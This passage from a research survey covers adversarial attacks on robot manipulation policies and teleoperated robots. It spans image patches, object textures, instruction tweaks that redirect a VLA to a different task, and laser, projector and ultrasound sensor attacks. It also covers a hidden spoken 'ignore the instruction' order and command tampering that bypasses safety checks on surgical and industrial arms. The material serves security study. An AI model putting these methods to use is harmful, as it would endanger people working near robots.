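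| Budget (levels out of 255) | Extra failures, endpoint only | Displacement | Extra failures, with flow steps | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98 | 1.41 | 98 | 1.91 |
| 2 | 87 | 0.94 | 91 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 17 | 0.21 | 38 | 0.48 |

Random noise at the largest budget caused no extra failures. Rewarding the flow steps made little difference to the failure rate at larger budgets, where the attack nearly always succeeded with or without this reward. But at one budget level, the reward more than doubled both the extra failures and the displacement.

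The same displacement can have very different effects on different tasks. On the main task, the endpoint-only attack with a budget of 2 displaced the commands by 0.94 and raised the failure rate by 87 points. On one of two further tasks, the attack with flow steps displaced them by nearly as much, 0.92, but raised the failure rate by only 47 points. The endpoint-only attack on that same task raised it by 43 points with a displacement of 0.54, so a 70% larger displacement added just 4 points. With a budget of 1, the attack with flow steps still shifted the commands by about 0.3 on both further tasks but caused almost no failures. Small differences in failure rate are uncertain because Pan and colleagues tested only eight or nine random seeds per condition, but the difference between tasks is much larger.

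These results seem to conflict with DRIFT in two ways. Attacking only the finished commands barely affected π0 in Tae and Lee's experiments but caused almost total failure in Pan and colleagues'. Rewarding more flow steps weakened Tae and Lee's patch, while rewarding all the steps strengthened Pan and colleagues' attack. The attacks differ too much to resolve the conflict. A patch has to work for every image, while Pan and colleagues optimize a new perturbation for each one. They also use five flow steps instead of ten and do not test an attack on the first step alone. Conflicting gradients may be a greater obstacle when a single small pattern has to work for a whole episode.

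### Transfer between models

Most of these attacks require access to the victim model's internals, so an attacker without it has to use a patch optimised on another model. The table lists the strongest patch tested for each pair of models. The success rates for DRIFT are derived from the attack success figures that Tae and Lee report.

| Study | Optimised on | Tested on | Success without patch | With patch |
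|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA for LIBERO-Long | OpenVLA for the other three suites | 84.1% | 0% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA for LIBERO-Long | OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.3% | 5.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA for LIBERO-Long | OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.0% | 43.5% |
| Tae and Lee | π0.5 | π0 | 95.0% | 72.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Original OpenVLA | LLaRA | 72.8% | 63.0% |
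| Tae and Lee | π0 | π0.5 | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA for LIBERO-Long | π0 (patch from simulation data) | 92.0% | 86.0% |

Patches transfer best between closely related models. The versions of OpenVLA share their pretraining, and OpenVLA-OFT builds on the same model, so a patch that works on several of them provides little evidence about robot policies in general.

Wang and colleagues also tested LLaRA, a separately developed VLA, in VIMA, another simulated manipulation benchmark. Averaged over four levels of difficulty, its failure rate rose from 27.2% to between 32.5% and 37.0%, depending on the patch. No attack objective was clearly more effective than the others. Wang and colleagues describe these increases as significant but do not report results for a random patch. On their own OpenVLA models, a random patch had raised the failure rate by almost 5 percentage points,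 so covering part of the image could account for much of the smaller increases on LLaRA.

Lu and colleagues designed their patch for transfer. It changes the internal features that the model computes from the image, rather than pushing the commands away from the recorded ones. During optimisation, they also add small changes to each image that counteract the patch, so that it has to rely on more stable features. Two further terms in the objective draw the model's attention toward the patch and push the patch's features away from the meaning of the instruction.

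Their argument for transfer is that different models represent images in related ways. If a linear map approximately converts one model's features into another's, then

change in victim's features ≥ σ × change in source model's features − error

Here σ is the smallest factor by which the map stretches a change in any direction. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map explained about 65% of the variation between the feature spaces they compared, but they do not report σ. If the map flattens even one direction, σ is zero and the inequality guarantees nothing. A change in features also might not cause a harmful movement.

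On OpenVLA-OFT, the patch reduced the success rate of the model trained on all suites to 5.8%, while the misclassification, action discrepancy and targeted patches left it between 41.3% and 69.3%. Lu and colleagues did not include the position-aware attack in this comparison. On π0, their patch reduced success only from 92% to 86%, and the best of the older patches reduced it to 88.5%. Each figure comes from 400 episodes, so the 2.5-point advantage could be chance. A version of their patch made from real-robot data reduced success to 83.5%.

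Even closely related flow-matching models differ in their specific weaknesses. The DRIFT patch for π0 reduced π0.5's success by 8.9%, hardly more than the 6.5% reduction from a random patch of the same size. A patch for π0.5 reduced π0's success by 24.7%, but Tae and Lee report no random patch of that size on π0 for comparison. They conclude that both models are vulnerable in the early flow steps but that each requires its own patch, so an effective attack needs gradients from the policy that controls the robot.

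## What recorded episodes show about how failure develops

Each altered command changes the next image, so researchers have to follow commands and motion through a whole episode to see how a failure develops. Li and colleagues did this for three world-action models, recomputing a small change to the camera image at every replanning step. Their attack, BadWAM, cut one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1% on LIBERO, but only from 92.1% to 84.4% on RoboTwin.

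### One attack on two benchmarks

The table gives success rates from 800 episodes per condition on LIBERO and 1,000 on RoboTwin.

| When the model forecasts the future | LIBERO, undisturbed | LIBERO, random noise | LIBERO, attack | RoboTwin, undisturbed | RoboTwin, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only during training | 96.5% | Not reported | 43.1% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| Together with commands | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 93.3% | 86.0% |
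| Before commands | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 92.9% | 75.4% |

For both models tested with a noise control, noise alone caused more than 70% of the loss. Optimising the perturbations added 9 to 10 percentage points, too much to be chance with this many episodes. The most striking result, the fall to 43.1%, has no noise control.

In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide part of the missing comparison between BadWAM and noise. They reran BadWAM on several world-action models, including FastWAM, the model behind the 43.1% result, but limited the change in each colour value to 4 levels instead of about 8. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, FastWAM succeeded in 78.8% of episodes under noise and 81.5% under BadWAM. On two related models, the averages for noise and BadWAM differed by about two points or less. At half the original budget, the optimisation added little or nothing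 to the effect of noise.

This is consistent with the original result, because the damage rises steeply with the budget. Under a variant of BadWAM, the model in the second row of the table succeeded 97.3% of the time with a budget of about 1 level, 63.0% at 8 levels and 0% at about 25.

The noise tests also help explain the gap between the benchmarks. In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, noise lowered FastWAM's score by about 18 points on LIBERO but only 5.5 on RoboTwin. The LIBERO version seems more sensitive to any image disturbance, perhaps because RoboTwin varies its scenes more during training. The model in the third row still lost 17.5 points on RoboTwin, so the benchmark is not the only factor.

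Success rates also varied widely between tasks. On the most affected model, 17 of the 40 LIBERO tasks fell to a success rate of 25% or less. Given the model's overall average, the other 23 must have averaged at least 56%.

These episodes come from a simulator that pauses while the attacker computes. The computation took 2.6 to 31 seconds per replanning step, depending on the number of queries, while the policies described earlier take a new image every 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. Li and colleagues note that their prototype also collects statistics and isn't optimised for speed. An attacker with access to the model's internals would not need to recompute anything during the episode. A single image change, optimised at the start, reduced success to 49.2% and 52.8% on the two models tested.

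### From a plausible start to a missed grasp

One recorded episode shows the attack on a LIBERO-Long task that requires the arm to pick up and place objects in sequence. Without the attack, the arm completes the task. Under attack, it starts with a plausible movement and reaches the right area, but gradually departs from the path the task requires. It knocks over nearby objects, fails to grip the second object firmly and never finishes the task.

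A few good commands could have returned the gripper to its path before it knocked over the objects. Afterwards, the error is probably much harder to correct, because the objects may lie in positions that no demonstration covered. *FailSafe* (2025), a system that injects errors into simulated episodes to teach robots to recover, explicitly allows for tasks that fail several steps after the original error.

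Li and colleagues present the episode as representative but do not count how many others followed the same course. They found that the attack mainly changed the translation and gripper commands in all three models, though the part of the action chunk that changed most differed between models. This pattern is partly a result of the attack's objective. Because the attack maximises action distance, it tends to change the numbers that move most easily, and flipping a gripper command from open to closed adds a lot of distance. The pattern does not show which of these errors made the arm fail.

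### Whether accumulated shift causes failure

Failed episodes had a much larger accumulated action distance than successful ones. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that failures often come from gradual drift rather than a single bad command. The example fits this explanation, but the totals are weak evidence for it because they are not adjusted for episode length. If every command were shifted by the same amount, an episode that fails at a limit of 220 commands would accumulate more than twice the distance of one that succeeds after 100.

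Dividing by the number of replanning steps would remove this effect, but large shifts late in an episode could still result from the failure rather than cause it. Once the arm is in an unfamiliar position, the policy's output may become more sensitive to small image changes.

In a smaller test on RoboTwin, Li and colleagues varied how strongly the attack had to preserve the model's forecast, which reduced the average shift in commands by up to 29%. The task success rate stayed between 84.2% and 88.3%, compared with 84.2% under the full attack and 94.2% without an attack. There was no clear relationship between the size of the shift and failure, though 120 episodes per setting may have been too few to detect a modest benefit from smaller shifts.

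Wu and colleagues compared a patch with random command errors of the same average size, which gives stronger evidence that size alone does not cause failure. Accumulated shift is therefore better treated as a marker of a successful attack than as a full explanation.

A more direct test would be to record the command errors from a BadWAM episode and add them to the commands in a run with clean images. If the arm still failed, those errors would be enough to cause failure. If it recovered, the original failure would also have depended on the altered images corrupting the policy's corrections.

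### Missing the goal and endangering people

Huang and colleagues built the ANNIE benchmark to measure danger separately from task failure. They based their safety rules on ISO/TS 15066, a standard for robots that work alongside people, and defined three kinds of violation:

- **Critical:** a robot holding a hazardous tool comes too close to a person.
- **Dangerous:** the arm or an object moves too fast near a person, or the gripper releases the object too early.
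- **Risky:** the robot touches something it should avoid, such as a wall or an unrelated object.

The benchmark has nine simulated tabletop scenarios, three in each category. Huang and colleagues attacked two imitation-learning policies, ACT and Baku, by altering every camera frame, and ran 20 test sequences per scenario. The results below show how much safety and task success can differ. Loss of success is relative to the undisturbed policy.

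| Scenario | Policy | Category | Safety violations | Loss of task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put apple into plate | Baku | Dangerous | 70% | 20% |
| Open box with scissors | Baku | Critical | 100% | 60% |
| Place cup on plate | ACT | Dangerous | 20% | 100% |
| Take coffee | ACT | Risky | 30% | 100% |

Baku violated the safety rule in every run with the scissors, including those in which it opened the box. A task failure rate would miss the violations in those successful runs. ACT's task success fell to zero with the cup, but it broke the safety rule in only a fifth of the runs.

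Averaging the scenario results over both policies gives violation rates of 72% for critical scenarios, 52% for dangerous ones and 50% for risky ones. The paper's introduction gives 52%, 67% and 50%, which don't match its detailed results. Huang and colleagues report no violation rates for the undisturbed policies, so some violations, especially collisions, might have occurred without an attack.

In the recorded episodes, the Baku policy's path turned sharply to one side and descended more steeply, while the ACT policy's path stayed close to the original. ACT still broke the safety rules in half of its runs, so a small departure can be enough when a person or obstacle is nearby. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference in paths to how the policies scale their commands. They did not test this by changing the scaling in either policy, and the two differ in other ways.

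Their action deviation score is a poor measure of such departures. It compares how far the attacked and original commands each lie from the dataset's average command, allowing for the normal spread on each axis. If the average is zero, reversing a command leaves this distance unchanged, so an arm moving in exactly the wrong direction could have no action deviation. The printed formula also adds the ratios over time without dividing by the number of steps, so it would give even an unaltered episode a large score. Many reported scores are close to zero, so the scores were probably averaged and the formula omits that step.

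The action consistency score, which measures the angle between successive commands, was at most 0.24 for ACT and ranged from 0.73 to 10.3 for Baku. Huang and colleagues give no unit, but the scores are probably in degrees, because the angle between two commands cannot be 10.3 radians. An arm can therefore approach a person without an abrupt turn that a monitor might detect.

In one scenario with Baku, altering every frame caused a violation in every run, while altering every second or third frame caused violations in fewer runs. An adaptive attack, which acted more often early in the movement and less often near the end, altered only one frame in 3.05 on average but also caused a violation in every run. Since it acted about as often as the attack that altered every third frame, its timing probably explains its advantage. This fits the theory that early errors persist unless the policy corrects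 them, but the result comes from a single scenario.

### Causing failure without steering the arm

An attacker who can make a robot arm fail cannot necessarily choose where it goes. To measure this kind of control, Dai and colleagues gave their attack a target, the largest value in the training data for one number in the command. They optimised one fixed image change per model and applied it to every frame of every task. They measured how far the executed commands moved toward the target, as a percentage of half the normal range. Unlike action distance, this measure has a sign, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

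The table averages their results over the four LIBERO suites.

| Model | Success under noise | Success under BadWAM | Success under targeted attack | Shift toward target, targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 78.8% | 81.5% | 0% | 77.0% |
| FastWAM-Joint | 87.8% | 85.8% | 0% | 67.3% |
| Faster-WAM | 88.5% | 89.3% | 0% | 76.5% |

Noise and BadWAM shifted commands by no more than 1.6% in either direction on any suite, even where they made many episodes fail. On LIBERO-Long, FastWAM's success fell from 94% to 52% under noise with almost no average shift along the chosen axis. The command errors could still have been large along other axes, or have alternated between positive and negative and cancelled out on average.

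An attack can ruin a task with much less than full control of the robot's commands. On another model, LingBot-VA, the targeted attack moved the commands only 18 to 20% of the way to the attacker's chosen values, but success fell to between 2% and 11%. If the attacked value is a translation command that uses LIBERO's full range, a 20% shift moves the robot's target position by 10 mm at every step. In direct-injection tests by Guo and colleagues, a smaller bias of 1.5 mm per axis, combined with rotation and gripper errors, reduced π0's success to 23.0%.

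Dai and colleagues executed one action chunk from each of 200 starting positions. The gripper ended an average of 27.4 cm from where the undisturbed commands would have taken it. In a variant of the attack that also kept the model's forecast close to normal, the distance was still 13.3 cm, so a plausible forecast does not guarantee a normal movement.

The size of the disturbance inside the model also did not reliably predict its effect on where the arm went. One direction accounted for 41 to 66% of the change, measured by squared size, that the attack made to the numbers passed between the model's layers. Keeping only the change along that direction reproduced at most 7% of the push toward the target. Fifteen weaker directions accounted for 11 to 18% of the change, but removing them cancelled 96 to 99% of the push in seven of the eight models.

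Even this targeted attack pushes the arm in one direction rather than to a chosen point. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), a study of attacks on policies that generate commands by removing noise, reports that reaching a point requires continual correction. In a simulated block-pushing task, an attack built on a fixed reference command drifted from the attacker's chosen direction as errors accumulated over 150 steps. An attack that kept adjusting to the robot's position, with a human operator involved, stayed close to that direction.

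### Completing the wrong task

An attacker can avoid much of this difficulty by making the policy perform a different task it has already learned. Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this by slightly changing the written instruction, without changing the image or the robot. The altered instruction still appeared to ask for the original task, but the arm performed a different one. For example, it put a bowl on a plate instead of on the stove.

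The experiments measured separately whether the original task failed and whether the object ended up where the attacker wanted. With π0.5 on LIBERO, the original task failed in 98.4% of eligible episodes, and both happened in 97.5%. Across nine models, the rate of both ranged from 82.8% to 97.5%. The altered instructions that succeeded differed from the originals by about three characters on average.

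An episode was eligible only if the policy could complete both tasks when asked plainly. For OpenVLA, which is less reliable at either task, the redirection rate over all episodes would be roughly 42 to 64%, instead of the reported 91.8%. For π0.5, it would be roughly 84 to 89%. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also searched for a new wording for each episode and scored it in that same episode. The results show that a harmful wording usually exists for a given starting position, but not that one wording works generally. The main results include no comparison with random misspellings of the same length.

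To examine how the redirection develops, the researchers ran the policy on images from attacked π0.5 episodes, using the plain instructions for the original task and the attacker's task. For most of the episode, the attacked commands were closer to those for the attacker's task. The difference was clearest where the two tasks required different movements. Restoring the model's normal internal response to the altered destination word removed the effect on the first commands, while doing the same for words such as "put" or "bowl" changed little.

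This differs from drift because the policy's feedback helps the attacker. If the gripper strays on its way to the plate, the policy steers it back toward the plate. Such an episode can be smooth, quick and skilful, so measures of jerkiness would not detect it.

The early part of a recording may show little sign that a failure is coming. *Cue the Flow* (2026) describes a non-adversarial method for steering a policy toward a chosen object. The first commands were often similar with and without steering, and the path turned toward the chosen object only as the gripper came near.

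### Successful episodes with worse motion

An arm can also complete the right task but perform it worse. Higham and colleagues compared successful LIBERO episodes before and after seven kinds of non-adversarial change, including new backgrounds, camera angles, lighting and starting positions. When only the background changed, π0.5's success on the spatial suite fell only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.1%, but its successful episodes typically took 10.3% longer and involved 26.4% more opening and closing of the gripper.

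Under a new camera angle, duration rose by 22.5% but the gripper's path grew by only 6.1%, so much of the extra time must have come from slower movement or pauses. The motion also became rougher, with average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) rising by 24.1%.

Across 63 combinations of model, task suite and perturbation, success rates tended to fall further when the gripper moved more (rank correlation 0.56) and episodes ran longer (0.52). The drop in success was not related to path length (−0.03). These correlations are too weak for success rate to serve as a measure of motion quality. On LIBERO-Long with image noise, for example, π0.5 succeeded more often than VLANeXt (76.4% against 71.3%), but its average jerk rose by 16.9%, compared with 2.2% for VLANeXt.

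Looking only at successful episodes can also hide damage. If a policy sometimes drops a bowl and picks it up again, a change that prevents this recovery turns those episodes into failures. The remaining successes may then look smoother and more consistent than before. Higham and colleagues found less variation under some changes and suggest this as one possible reason.

An attack can make a task take far longer. In one episode from *RefCloth* (2026), a study of tablecloths with adversarial patterns, π0.5 took 348 steps to complete a task that took 92 with a plain cloth. The study's recorded paths contain erratic up-and-down movements and detours on the approach. The 348-step episode would have counted as a failure under the 220-step limit that some studies use for the same LIBERO suite.

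### Patterns of failure

The recordings and related experiments support five patterns, which can occur together in one episode.

| Pattern | What the arm does | Command error that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Moves gradually off course, though each step looks plausible | Small errors that keep pushing the same way |
| Stall | Stops, or moves too slowly to finish | Movements that are too short or zero |
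| Overshoot | Goes past the target | Movements that are too long or arrive too late |
| Missed contact | Closes the gripper beside the object or before reaching it | A small position error at the grasp, or a mistimed gripper command |
| Redirection | Moves competently to the wrong object or place | Commands suited to a different task |

Drift can become serious within a single action chunk. *SilentDrift* (2026), a study of attacks planted during training, calculates that an error of 1 mm per step adds up to 5 cm over a chunk of 50 commands, before the policy receives another image.

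Most evidence on stalls comes from deliberately imposed errors. The three basic failures in *FailSafe* are translation errors, rotation errors, and an arm that stays stuck for a period. Wang and colleagues designed patches to stall the arm by holding commands at zero, but the resulting failure rates do not confirm that the arm stopped.

*Cue the Flow* applies steering of the same strength throughout an episode, which can be too much when the arm needs to move precisely. Its documented failures include overshooting and unstable grasps. Delayed commands can have a similar effect.

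All of these patterns except redirection can look much like ordinary robot errors. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) documents failures that occurred without an attacker. Misalignments of less than a centimetre made the gripper close on air, and in long tasks accumulated errors pulled the arm off course, often after it had completed part of the job. Redirection has an ordinary counterpart too, since policies sometimes choose the wrong object without interference.

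To attribute a failure to an attack, researchers need a matching run without the attack. Tae and Lee could trace the gripper's early closing to their patch because they started the patched and unpatched arms from identical positions.

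## Trials on physical robots

Runs are harder to match on a physical arm than in simulation, because the objects, the lighting and the arm cannot be returned to exactly the same state. Physical trials therefore need either many attempts or an effect clear enough to show in a few. Some researchers have attacked learned policies through the camera. Others have altered the commands sent to surgical and industrial robots, which are controlled by people or fixed programs.

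### Patterns in the camera's view

Wang and colleagues used a UR10e arm with a gripper and a single fixed webcam to test a patch from their action discrepancy attack. They report a success rate of slightly more than 43% over 100 trials, compared with up to 100% in simulation.

Wang and colleagues name grasping, placement and manipulation as the three tasks in the main paper, but their supplement lists four: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot in a bowl, and turning a pot upright. The three may be categories of task. Because no result is given for each task, readers cannot tell whether the patch disrupted all of them or made one fail almost every time.

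Wang and colleagues counted only tasks that the policy could already do, but it might still fail these occasionally. If it normally completes a task 80% of the time, 20% of trials would fail even without a patch. The paper reports neither a normal failure rate for the selected tasks nor a physical trial with a random patch, so the attack may have caused fewer failures than 43% suggests. With 100 independent trials, chance also leaves an uncertainty of about 10 percentage points either way.

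In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the adversarial pattern on the object the robot has to handle. LIBERO's simulator cannot calculate how changing an object's colours would alter the robot's commands, so the team kept the simulator's background but drew the object with a second program that can, matching the object's position and lighting in the simulator. An optimiser then adjusted the colours to increase the action distance between the commands for the patterned object and those for the plain one.

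The optimiser gives more weight to moments when the image changes quickly or abruptly. In one example, the grasp has a weight of 0.90, while the start of the movement and the final placement each have 0.20. These weights concentrate the attack on the grasp, where a small position error does the most harm.

The researchers 3D-printed plain and patterned objects and used a Franka Panda arm with one camera. They repeated each task 100 times. They also tested a flat patch made with Wang and colleagues' method, and a version optimised to withstand changes in viewpoint and image quality.

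| Attack | Arm | Physical failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat patch (Wang and colleagues) | UR10e | 43% |
| Flat patch (*Tex3D*) | Franka Panda | 40.8–50.8% |
| Flat patch optimised for varied conditions (*Tex3D*) | Franka Panda | 49.8–56.6% |
| Pattern on the object (*Tex3D*) | Franka Panda | 66.8–67.6% |

The ranges cover different position offsets. They are probably averages over several tasks, because 100 trials of a single task would produce whole percentages.

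The flat patch performed about as well as it had for Wang and colleagues, who used a different arm in a different laboratory, so it is more credible that such patches have some physical effect. But the main text of Chen and colleagues' *Tex3D* gives no physical failure rate for the plain objects, so the table is better evidence for the ranking of the three attacks than for the size of any one effect. In their simulations, ordinary colour changes and random noise on the object added only a few points to the failure rate.

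### What weakens a pattern outside simulation

Viewpoint has the clearest effect. In the simulated tests by Wang and colleagues, the patch always appeared upright in the same part of the image. A physical patch looks smaller from farther away and distorted from the side, and the arm can pass in front of it. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the robot's failure rate with the flat patch fell from 100% to 67.4% when they changed the camera angle and to 63.4% when they rotated the object. With the pattern on the object, the failure rate was still between 80.8% and 88.1% under such changes.

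A printer cannot reproduce every colour that an optimiser can choose, and shadows, glare and the camera's exposure further change the colours that reach the policy. In simulation, halving the maximum contrast of Tae and Lee's patch removed nearly all its effect. A printed patch that lost half its contrast might also fail, if physical patches have a similar threshold.

Researchers can partly compensate by varying the conditions during optimisation. Wang and colleagues varied only the rotation and skew of their patch. Chen and colleagues also varied distance, brightness, contrast, blur, object pose and viewpoint. For the flat patch, this raised the physical failure rate by roughly 6 to 9 points. Attaching the pattern to the object raised it further, perhaps because the policy has to look at the object to complete the task. Neither team separates the effects of printing and lighting in its main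 paper.

A patch's effect may also depend on how the robot looks. Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their patches resembled the joints of a robot arm. They suggest that the models learned from a narrow range of robots and camera views, so a patch that looks like part of the arm causes errors. If so, the same patch could have less effect on a robot of a different shape or colour.

Controller limits can reduce the danger of an attack without preventing task failure. The action discrepancy attack tends to produce very large movements, which a physical controller may shorten or reject. Limits would lower the failure rate only if they kept the gripper close enough to its path for the policy to recover. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the UR10e's limits took effect.

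### Lasers, projectors and sound

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked the sensors without access to the policy. They used a laser to blind the camera and a projector to add false images to the scene. A flickering laser and electromagnetic interference produced coloured stripes, and the interference also joined parts of different frames. Ultrasound disturbed the motion sensor in the camera's stabiliser, which corrected for movement that had not occurred and blurred the image.

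The test robot was a Franka Panda with one camera facing the table and another on its wrist. The researchers fine-tuned four policies on an hour of recorded demonstrations. Each policy then tried to pick up and place a block ten times under each attack. Without an attack, OpenVLA succeeded 5 times out of 10, OpenVLA-OFT 8 times, and π0 and π0-FAST 10 times each. Under the six camera attacks, the four policies succeeded in only 12 of 240 runs, 11 of them with π0.

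The table compares π0's physical results with its success in simulation at the strongest setting, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

| Camera attack | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 10 of 10 |
| Blinding laser | 53% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected image | 91% | 1 of 10 |
| Stripes from interference | 93% | 6 of 10 |
| Wrongly joined frames | 76% | 0 of 10 |
| Stripes from a laser | 76% | 3 of 10 |
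| Ultrasound blur | 61% | 1 of 10 |

Lu and colleagues describe the physical and simulated results as strongly aligned. This is fair for OpenVLA, which did badly in both, but not for π0. A projected image hardly affected π0 in simulation, yet the physical arm succeeded in only one of ten runs. Ten runs are too few for precise estimates, since even 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%, but this gap between simulation and the physical arm is far too large to be due to chance.

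Unlike the patches, these attacks did more harm on physical robots than in simulation. One possible reason is that the simulated settings were milder than the real signals. Another is that an hour of demonstrations may have produced less robust policies than fine-tuning on LIBERO. The policies also performed different tasks, so the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers observed four kinds of failure: the gripper opened and dropped the object, or the arm hit something, grasped the wrong object, or moved erratically. They do not report how often each occurred. Blinding the camera would probably make any vision-based policy fail, so the high failure rates don't show that an attacker can choose the resulting movement.

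Another attack added a hidden spoken order to the robot's microphone input, telling it to ignore the instruction and stay still. OpenVLA-OFT then failed every run, while π0 and π0-FAST succeeded in 9 out of 10. A policy that follows language more closely may be easier to stall this way.

### Changing a surgeon's commands

The Raven II is a research robot for remote surgery, with two arms that an operator controls over a network. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, placed a computer between the operator's console and the robot to alter commands. They reversed or randomly rescaled the commanded changes of position and rotation, switched the grippers between open and closed, and combined these changes. During these attacks, student volunteers used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons.

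A single altered gripper command could seriously disrupt the task. Position changes were the least noticeable, as long as they stayed within the robot's permitted range. When an altered command required too much motor current, the robot's safety mechanism limited the current and the arm moved noticeably more slowly. Bonaci and colleagues do not report how far the tools moved from their intended paths.

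Five volunteers rated the difficulty of the exercise from 0 to 7. The average rating for the whole task rose from 4.4 to 5.2 under attack. All five finished the task, and they adapted within 1 to 1.5 seconds, even when the attack completely reversed the arms. Random combinations of changes caused errors, including dropped blocks, movements outside the workspace and emergency stops. The volunteers knew that an attack might occur, which probably helped them adapt.

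Reversing commands makes each correction increase the error, which a constant push does not do. An operator who would normally shrink an offset by a tenth at each step instead enlarges it by a tenth. The volunteers overcame this by learning to move their hands the other way. A policy that responds only to the current image could not adapt like this during an episode.

Delay was also harmful. Three volunteers finished the exercise in 33 to 65 seconds without added delay, but took 72 to 745 seconds when the researchers delayed both the commands and the robot's feedback by up to about 0.7 seconds. Lost commands did less harm. The robot remained usable with more than half of its individual commands missing, although grasping became difficult. With 90% missing, it was almost unusable for small, precise movements. *LIBERO-MOR* also found in simulation that delay did more harm than lost commands.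 The Raven II receives about 1,000 commands a second, so losing a few matters less than it would at the 20 commands a second used in LIBERO.

The robot's emergency stop reacted to commands that would move an arm too fast or outside its permitted area. Bonaci and colleagues found that they could trigger it with a single false command and keep the robot from resuming work by triggering it repeatedly. The stop prevented dangerous movement but gave the attacker an easy way to interrupt an operation.

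In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016) attacked the same type of robot from inside its control computer. The robot's software converts each movement of the operator's hand into joint positions and then into motor commands, which it checks against safety limits before sending them to the motors. The researchers altered the commands after this check, so the motors received commands that the software had not checked.

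The altered commands made the arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, at an average speed of roughly a metre per second. An operator would not have time to respond, since Bonaci's volunteers needed at least a second to adapt. Some alterations could instead send the robot into an emergency stop. Alemzadeh and colleagues designed the attack to start only while the operator was pressing the foot pedal, because the brakes hold the arms still at other times.

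### Changing how an industrial arm follows its commands

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, changed how a robot arm carried out correct commands. They used software flaws to take control of the computer of an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed industrial robot that operates inside a cage. They then halved the proportional gain of the first joint, which determines how strongly the controller responds when the joint is away from its target position. With a lower gain, the joint follows its target less closely and no longer moves in step with the others.

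They then programmed the robot to move its tool along a straight horizontal line. The tool's path bent but stayed within 2 mm of the normal path. That difference would hardly matter when placing a bowl on a plate in LIBERO, but the researchers note that it could ruin a part in precise machining.

Quarta and colleagues do not describe any reaction from the robot's built-in checks during this movement. When they examined the controller's software, they found that an attacker who controlled the main computer could easily bypass its checks on speed and position. They also altered the handheld control panel to show the motors as off while they were on, which could lead a worker to approach a robot that was ready to move.

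For the most destructive attack, the researchers prepared settings meant to drive the joints beyond their physical limits, but did not run them because the robot and its installation had cost about $75,000. The evidence for this attack is therefore the judgement of a technician who normally operates the robot, who reviewed the settings and agreed that they would damage it.

| Study | What changed | Movement of the tool | Built-in checks |
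|---|---|---|---|
| Bonaci and colleagues | Operator's commands on the network | Distance not reported | Limited motor current or stopped the robot |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | Motor commands after the safety check | A few millimetres within milliseconds | Approved the original command; some attacks ended in an emergency stop |
| Quarta and colleagues | Response of one joint | Less than 2 mm off a straight line | No reaction described |

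Ueda and Blevins (2024) used a FANUC industrial arm in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks* and found that altered motion can go undetected when the monitor relies on signals the attacker also controls.

### Access, sample size and realism

Camera attacks need less access to the robot than command attacks. Designing the patches and patterned objects requires a copy of a suitable model, but afterwards someone only has to place them in the camera's view. Lasers, projectors and ultrasound require no model, but the equipment must be close enough to affect the camera. The greater access needed for a command attack allows more precise changes, such as halving the gain on the ABB arm. None of the physical camera trials showed comparable control over the direction or size of a movement.

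The camera trials also have larger samples, with 100 trials in one study, 100 for each task in another and 240 attacked runs in the third. Bonaci and colleagues collected ratings of altered commands from five people, and Quarta and colleagues measured a single type of movement. A small sample can still show that an attack is possible. One clear measurement can establish that halving a gain bends a normally straight path, but not how large the effect would be on other movements or robots. Estimating a failure rate requires many trials and a comparison without the attack, which only *Phantom Menace* clearly provides.

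The camera trials used current types of policy, but on simple tabletop tasks with blocks and toy-sized objects. The command trials used robots with the kinds of safety mechanism found in hospitals and factories, but a student or a fixed program directed the movement. None of the researchers altered a learned policy's commands on a physical arm, and the main results of the camera trials are counts of success and failure, not measurements of how much each command changed in direction or length. Evidence on how a command error of known size affects a learned policy therefore still comes from simulation.

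### Evidence from robots in use

None of these studies reports an attack of this kind on a robot in ordinary use. They are laboratory experiments, so they cannot show whether one has happened. According to Physics Today's *Security flaws revealed in teleoperated surgical robots* (2015), no malfunction of a surgical robot caused by its network connection to the surgeon had been recorded, but that statement is more than a decade old and does not cover factories.

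Using search engines that index internet-connected devices, Quarta and colleagues found 28 entries that matched the products of five robot manufacturers. Three were distinct ABB controllers, one of which allowed access without a password. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to connect to them. ABB issued a security advisory and fixed or reduced the flaws they had reported, but such an advisory is not evidence of an attack. *Rogue Robots*, an account of the same research by the security company Trend Micro, mentions tens of thousands of industrial devices on public internet addresses, but says only that these could include robots.

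Quarta and colleagues also surveyed 50 robotics specialists, of whom 20 replied. About 30% had robots accessible from the internet, and 76% had never commissioned a professional security assessment. The sample is too small to represent the industry, but it suggests that some operators would be unlikely to recognise an attack. Alemzadeh and colleagues point out that the effects of their attack are hard to distinguish from those of an accidental fault. A path that is 2 mm off could likewise be mistaken for the result of wear or poor calibration.

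## Trials of defences

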